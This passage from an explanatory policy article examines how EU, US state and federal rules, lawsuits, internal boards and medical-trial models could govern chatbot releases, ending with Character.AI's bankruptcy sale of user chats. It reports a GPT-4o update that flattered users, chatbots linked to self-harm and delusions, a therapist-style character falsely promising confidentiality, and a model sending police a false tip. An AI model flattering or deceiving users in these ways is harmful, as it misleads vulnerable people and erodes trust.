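The same company could release a general chatbot to everyone in the EU without doing any of this. It would have to tell users they were talking to a machine, but not that it had changed the machine or what it hoped to learn from them. These articles would not require consent for an A/B test of an update either, because they cover only high-risk systems, and only before sale.

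A high-risk system has to meet certain requirements before it goes on sale. The law requires consent from people who take part in earlier tests because the system may not meet those requirements yet. That makes sense for hiring software, but a general chatbot never has to meet them, so its users get neither the consent nor the assessment that is supposed to make consent unnecessary.

Once a high-risk system is on sale, its provider must keep collecting data on how it performs and report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. The provider has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report most other incidents. But the Omnibus postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on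 AI enters into force today* (2026) describes this delay as the Omnibus's most consequential change.

### What Europe can do about a general chatbot

The AI Act regulates chatbots mainly through the models inside them. It presumes that a general model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that leading models passed years ago. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

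They could cover some harms to ordinary users. A code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the code is aimed at the strategic distortion of what large numbers of people believe or do, and a chatbot that flatters people because they like being flattered may not count. Incident reports raise the same causation problem as the lawsuits, because a company can say in good faith that it doesn't know whether its chatbot led to a user's death.

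The European Union's AI Office, part of the Commission, has the powers of a market surveillance authority, so it can order an AI system withdrawn from the market or recalled. It has sole authority over most AI systems whose underlying model was developed by the provider or another company in the same group. ChatGPT and Gemini fit this description. The office's powers exist to enforce the AI Act's requirements, so it is less clear what it could do about a chatbot that made people lonelier without breaking any of them. The office may also be slow. If a national authority asks it to act, it has four months to say whether it will, and a company that updates its chatbot monthly would have replaced the version in question about four times by then.

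One new rule does set a condition for release. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban extends to general systems if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against them. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. Nobody inspects the system beforehand, but a company that releases it without safeguards breaks the law even if nobody has yet proved an injury. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for other known failures, such as encouraging a user's delusions. It would be harder to enforce, because people disagree more often about whether a reply encouraged a delusion than about whether a picture shows a naked person.

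In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority used a law older than ChatGPT to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the chatbot was unavailable in the country for about four weeks. The authority objected to the lack of age checks and to how OpenAI had obtained and used personal data. OpenAI restored access after adding an age question and a form for opting out of having personal data used in training. The case shows that a single regulator can stop a popular chatbot quickly, at least in one country, if it has clear legal grounds.

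### American state laws

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The update that made GPT-4o flatter users probably would not have counted as a substantial modification.

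The law defines catastrophe narrowly. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and it must be of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. If an update contributed to 60 suicides over three months, in 60 separate conversations, the outcome would be worse than some incidents the law covers. But it would probably not trigger a report, because no single incident caused the deaths.

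New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after a deal that removed this ban and brought the bill close to California's law. The final version mostly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

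SB 243 comes closer to the harms that chatbot users have reported. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The definition leaves out customer-service bots but could well include ChatGPT. Operators need a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 each time. (New York has had a similar law on AI companions since November 2025.)

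From July 2027, these operators must also report each year how many users they referred to crisis services. Companies have so far released this kind of evidence only voluntarily. The public figures will be hard to interpret, because an increase could mean that the chatbot is upsetting more people or that the company has installed a better detector. The law does not require the company to find out what happened to users after a referral, or to compare one version of the chatbot with another.

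The federal government has shown more interest in limiting these laws than in adding to them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. That month, 24 attorneys general objected to a separate move by the Federal Communications Commission towards overriding such laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

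### Investigations and lawsuits

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and look for harm to children before and after release. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement. An ethics board would ask much the same questions, but the commission was using a power to study an industry, which does not let it suspend a product. An earlier study of social media and video companies began in December 2020 and did not produce its report until September 2024. The commission can use what it learns in later enforcement, but the chatbots it asked about may no longer be in use by then.

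State attorneys general can act faster. In January 2026, California's attorney general sent xAI a letter demanding that it immediately stop the creation of sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). His office had opened an investigation into images made with Grok days earlier. Such a letter is a threat to sue, not a court order, and it is more likely to work if the conduct is plainly illegal.

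Kentucky brought the first state lawsuit over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). The state accuses Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, of exposing minors to harm through a human-like design and poor safeguards. CompliancePoint's *Kentucky AG Sues AI Chatbot Company for Violating Privacy* reports that the state wants an injunction against deceptive or unfair practices and $2,000 for each wilful violation. An injunction would give the state some control over later versions of the chatbot, because the company could face further penalties if it continued those practices.

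Even before a court rules, a company may change its product to limit its legal risk. In autumn 2025, Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day while it prepared to end their open-ended chats by 25 November. It said this was partly a response to regulators' questions (Fortune, 2025). In 2026 it settled several suits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. A settlement can compensate a family sooner than a trial would, but no court then decides what a safe chatbot would have done, and other companies learn little from it. Teenagers had also been using the product for years before the company restricted their access.

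California and Delaware had unusual leverage over OpenAI because a nonprofit controlled the company. When OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, the two attorneys general told its board that the plan "is subject to review" and pressed it on child safety, according to Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter*. In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" after talking to Altman (Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)). The states allowed the restructuring in October in return for safety commitments. They could not have bargained this way with Google or Meta, which have no charitable mission for a state to protect.

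### Whether a company's own bodies can stop a launch

One of those commitments concerned OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release. On paper, it is the strongest internal check at OpenAI, because it belongs to the nonprofit and the company has promised two states to keep it.

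OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI cannot block a launch. OpenAI set it up in October 2025, with eight researchers and clinicians, to advise on what healthy use of AI looks like, and said that the company remained responsible for its own decisions. The members can warn OpenAI about a plan and presumably resign in public if it ignores them. They may still do more good than the committee on most days, since they know about loneliness and adolescence, and ordinary updates probably never reach the directors.

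The power to stop a launch does little good if good test results outweigh every doubt. In April 2025 OpenAI knew that some expert testers thought the flattering update felt slightly off, but launched it anyway because the test scores and A/B results looked good. A committee with a veto might have made the same choice. A useful body would see testers' comments and raw results before the launch, and would decide in advance which results or doubts required a delay. The public could judge its independence by what happened when it disagreed with management. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra isn't evidence of such independence, because there is no sign that the company's leaders wanted to release the model and somebody vetoed it.

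### What medicine does differently

A company that develops a new medicine normally tests it on a few dozen people, then on a few hundred, then on hundreds or thousands in trials with a comparison group. It needs a regulator's permission to start the trials and again to sell the medicine. In large trials, an independent safety board reviews the results during the trial. The board can see which patients received the medicine, which the company's staff usually cannot, and it can recommend stopping the trial. After approval, American manufacturers have 15 days to report side effects that are both serious and unexpected.

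The painkiller Vioxx shows why the comparison group matters even after approval. American regulators approved it in 1999, and tens of millions of people took it. Many were of an age at which heart attacks are common, so an individual doctor whose patient had one had little reason to blame the drug. Its maker, Merck, was meanwhile testing whether it also prevented growths in the bowel. In that trial, 46 of 1,287 people on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 of 1,299 on a placebo. The difference of 20 is about 2.4 times its standard deviation:

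20 / √(46 + 26) ≈ 2.4

The safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. Individual reports of suicidal crises among chatbot users have the same weakness as those doctors' observations.

The extra risk in the trial became visible only after about 18 months. A chatbot company that releases a new version every four weeks would have released about twenty in that time. It cannot run a three-year trial of each, because every version would be obsolete before its trial ended. This is the best argument against simply copying the rules for medicines. A medicine also has a stated purpose, so a regulator can ask whether it works, whereas people use the same chatbot to write code and to talk about their divorce.

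An independent board could monitor a permanent comparison instead of a single version, for example between volunteers who get every update immediately and volunteers who get one only every six months. The board would learn about the effects of constant updating, which is what users experience. The company would have to agree beforehand on which results would stop a rollout, and give the board the right to tell a regulator if the company continued anyway.

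The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a plan that lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again, but it needs new permission for anything outside the plan. A chatbot company could agree to similar limits. Faster answers and better arithmetic would go ahead after routine tests, while a warmer personality or a longer memory would need a slower rollout. But a chatbot's manner can change by accident, as GPT-4o's did, so the tests would have to look for changes the company did not intend.

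Side-effect reporting would be the easiest part to copy. A doctor or relative could report a suspected case to a public body, and the chatbot could display a version number to include in the report. These reports work best for strange new harms, such as a sudden run of people who believe that a chatbot has chosen them for a mission. They would also reach someone outside the company. In 2026 Anthropic took two months to detect and report a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police, and only Anthropic was in a position to notice it.

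### What happens to the chats when a company fails

Medical researchers usually have to say in advance who will keep participants' data and for how long. Chatbot users rely on a privacy policy, which may stop applying if the company fails. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put its platform up for auction, including the models and users' conversations.

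In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) puts the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, about a tenth of them registered to minors. The chats cover subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and the company had linked them to users' profiles, internet addresses and, for users it had flagged, risk scores. Some people had confided in characters that posed as therapists. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, reports that when consumer groups tested one of these characters, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me".

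The company's privacy policy stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but a clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Privacy Policy* also allowed the company to disclose information in a sale of its assets. Character Technologies argued that this clause permitted the transfer. American bankruptcy law lets a company sell personal data if the sale is consistent with its privacy policy. If it isn't, a court can still approve the sale after hearing from a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert, unless someone shows that the sale would break other laws. The crypto lender Celsius made a similar argument about the financial data of some 600,000 customers, according to *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* (2025).

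At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, and the role went to the data privacy expert Lucy Thompson (Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*). She can advise the judge but cannot veto the sale. The opening bid of $10 million came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company that was one day old when Character Technologies chose it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported that the bidder's contract would transfer the chats without further consent and end the promises about users' privacy when the sale closed. The judge made Character Technologies reveal who was behind the bidder, and it named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

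Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney offered another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Character.ai denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the new owner would keep the platform running and that chat histories would transfer so people could continue their conversations, but that under-18s' accounts and data would not transfer.

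Excluding the minors' accounts improves on the opening terms and suggests that the states' objection had some effect. But it protects only the minors whom the company has identified, and data from a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 may still be in the files. The sale also includes the models, which Jones argues may have been built with data the company had no right to collect or use. If the company trained the models on children's chats, deleting the accounts would not remove what the models had learned.

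Adult users have less protection. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* points out that a buyer could use their chats to train other models, a purpose that a company's original privacy policy almost certainly did not mention. It adds that a bankruptcy sale may not override European or Californian privacy law, so users there may have somewhat more protection. The new owner will also control how the characters behave towards people who are already attached to them and, like the old owner, can change that without asking anyone.

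The bankruptcy also shows a weakness in lawsuits as a form of control. The two bids come to about $52 million, which people with unpaid claims would have to share with the company's other creditors. If a chatbot did $200 million of harm and its maker had only $52 million, the victims could recover at most about a quarter of their losses. A start-up with so few assets has less reason to be careful than a company the size of Google, because it cannot lose more than it has. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer would want to know about a risky update before having to pay for the harm it caused.

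The court planned to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to close it around the end of the month. The attorneys general had asked that any sale leave out sensitive data and include conditions to protect users. They objected to terms that would have let the buyer refuse requests to delete chats.
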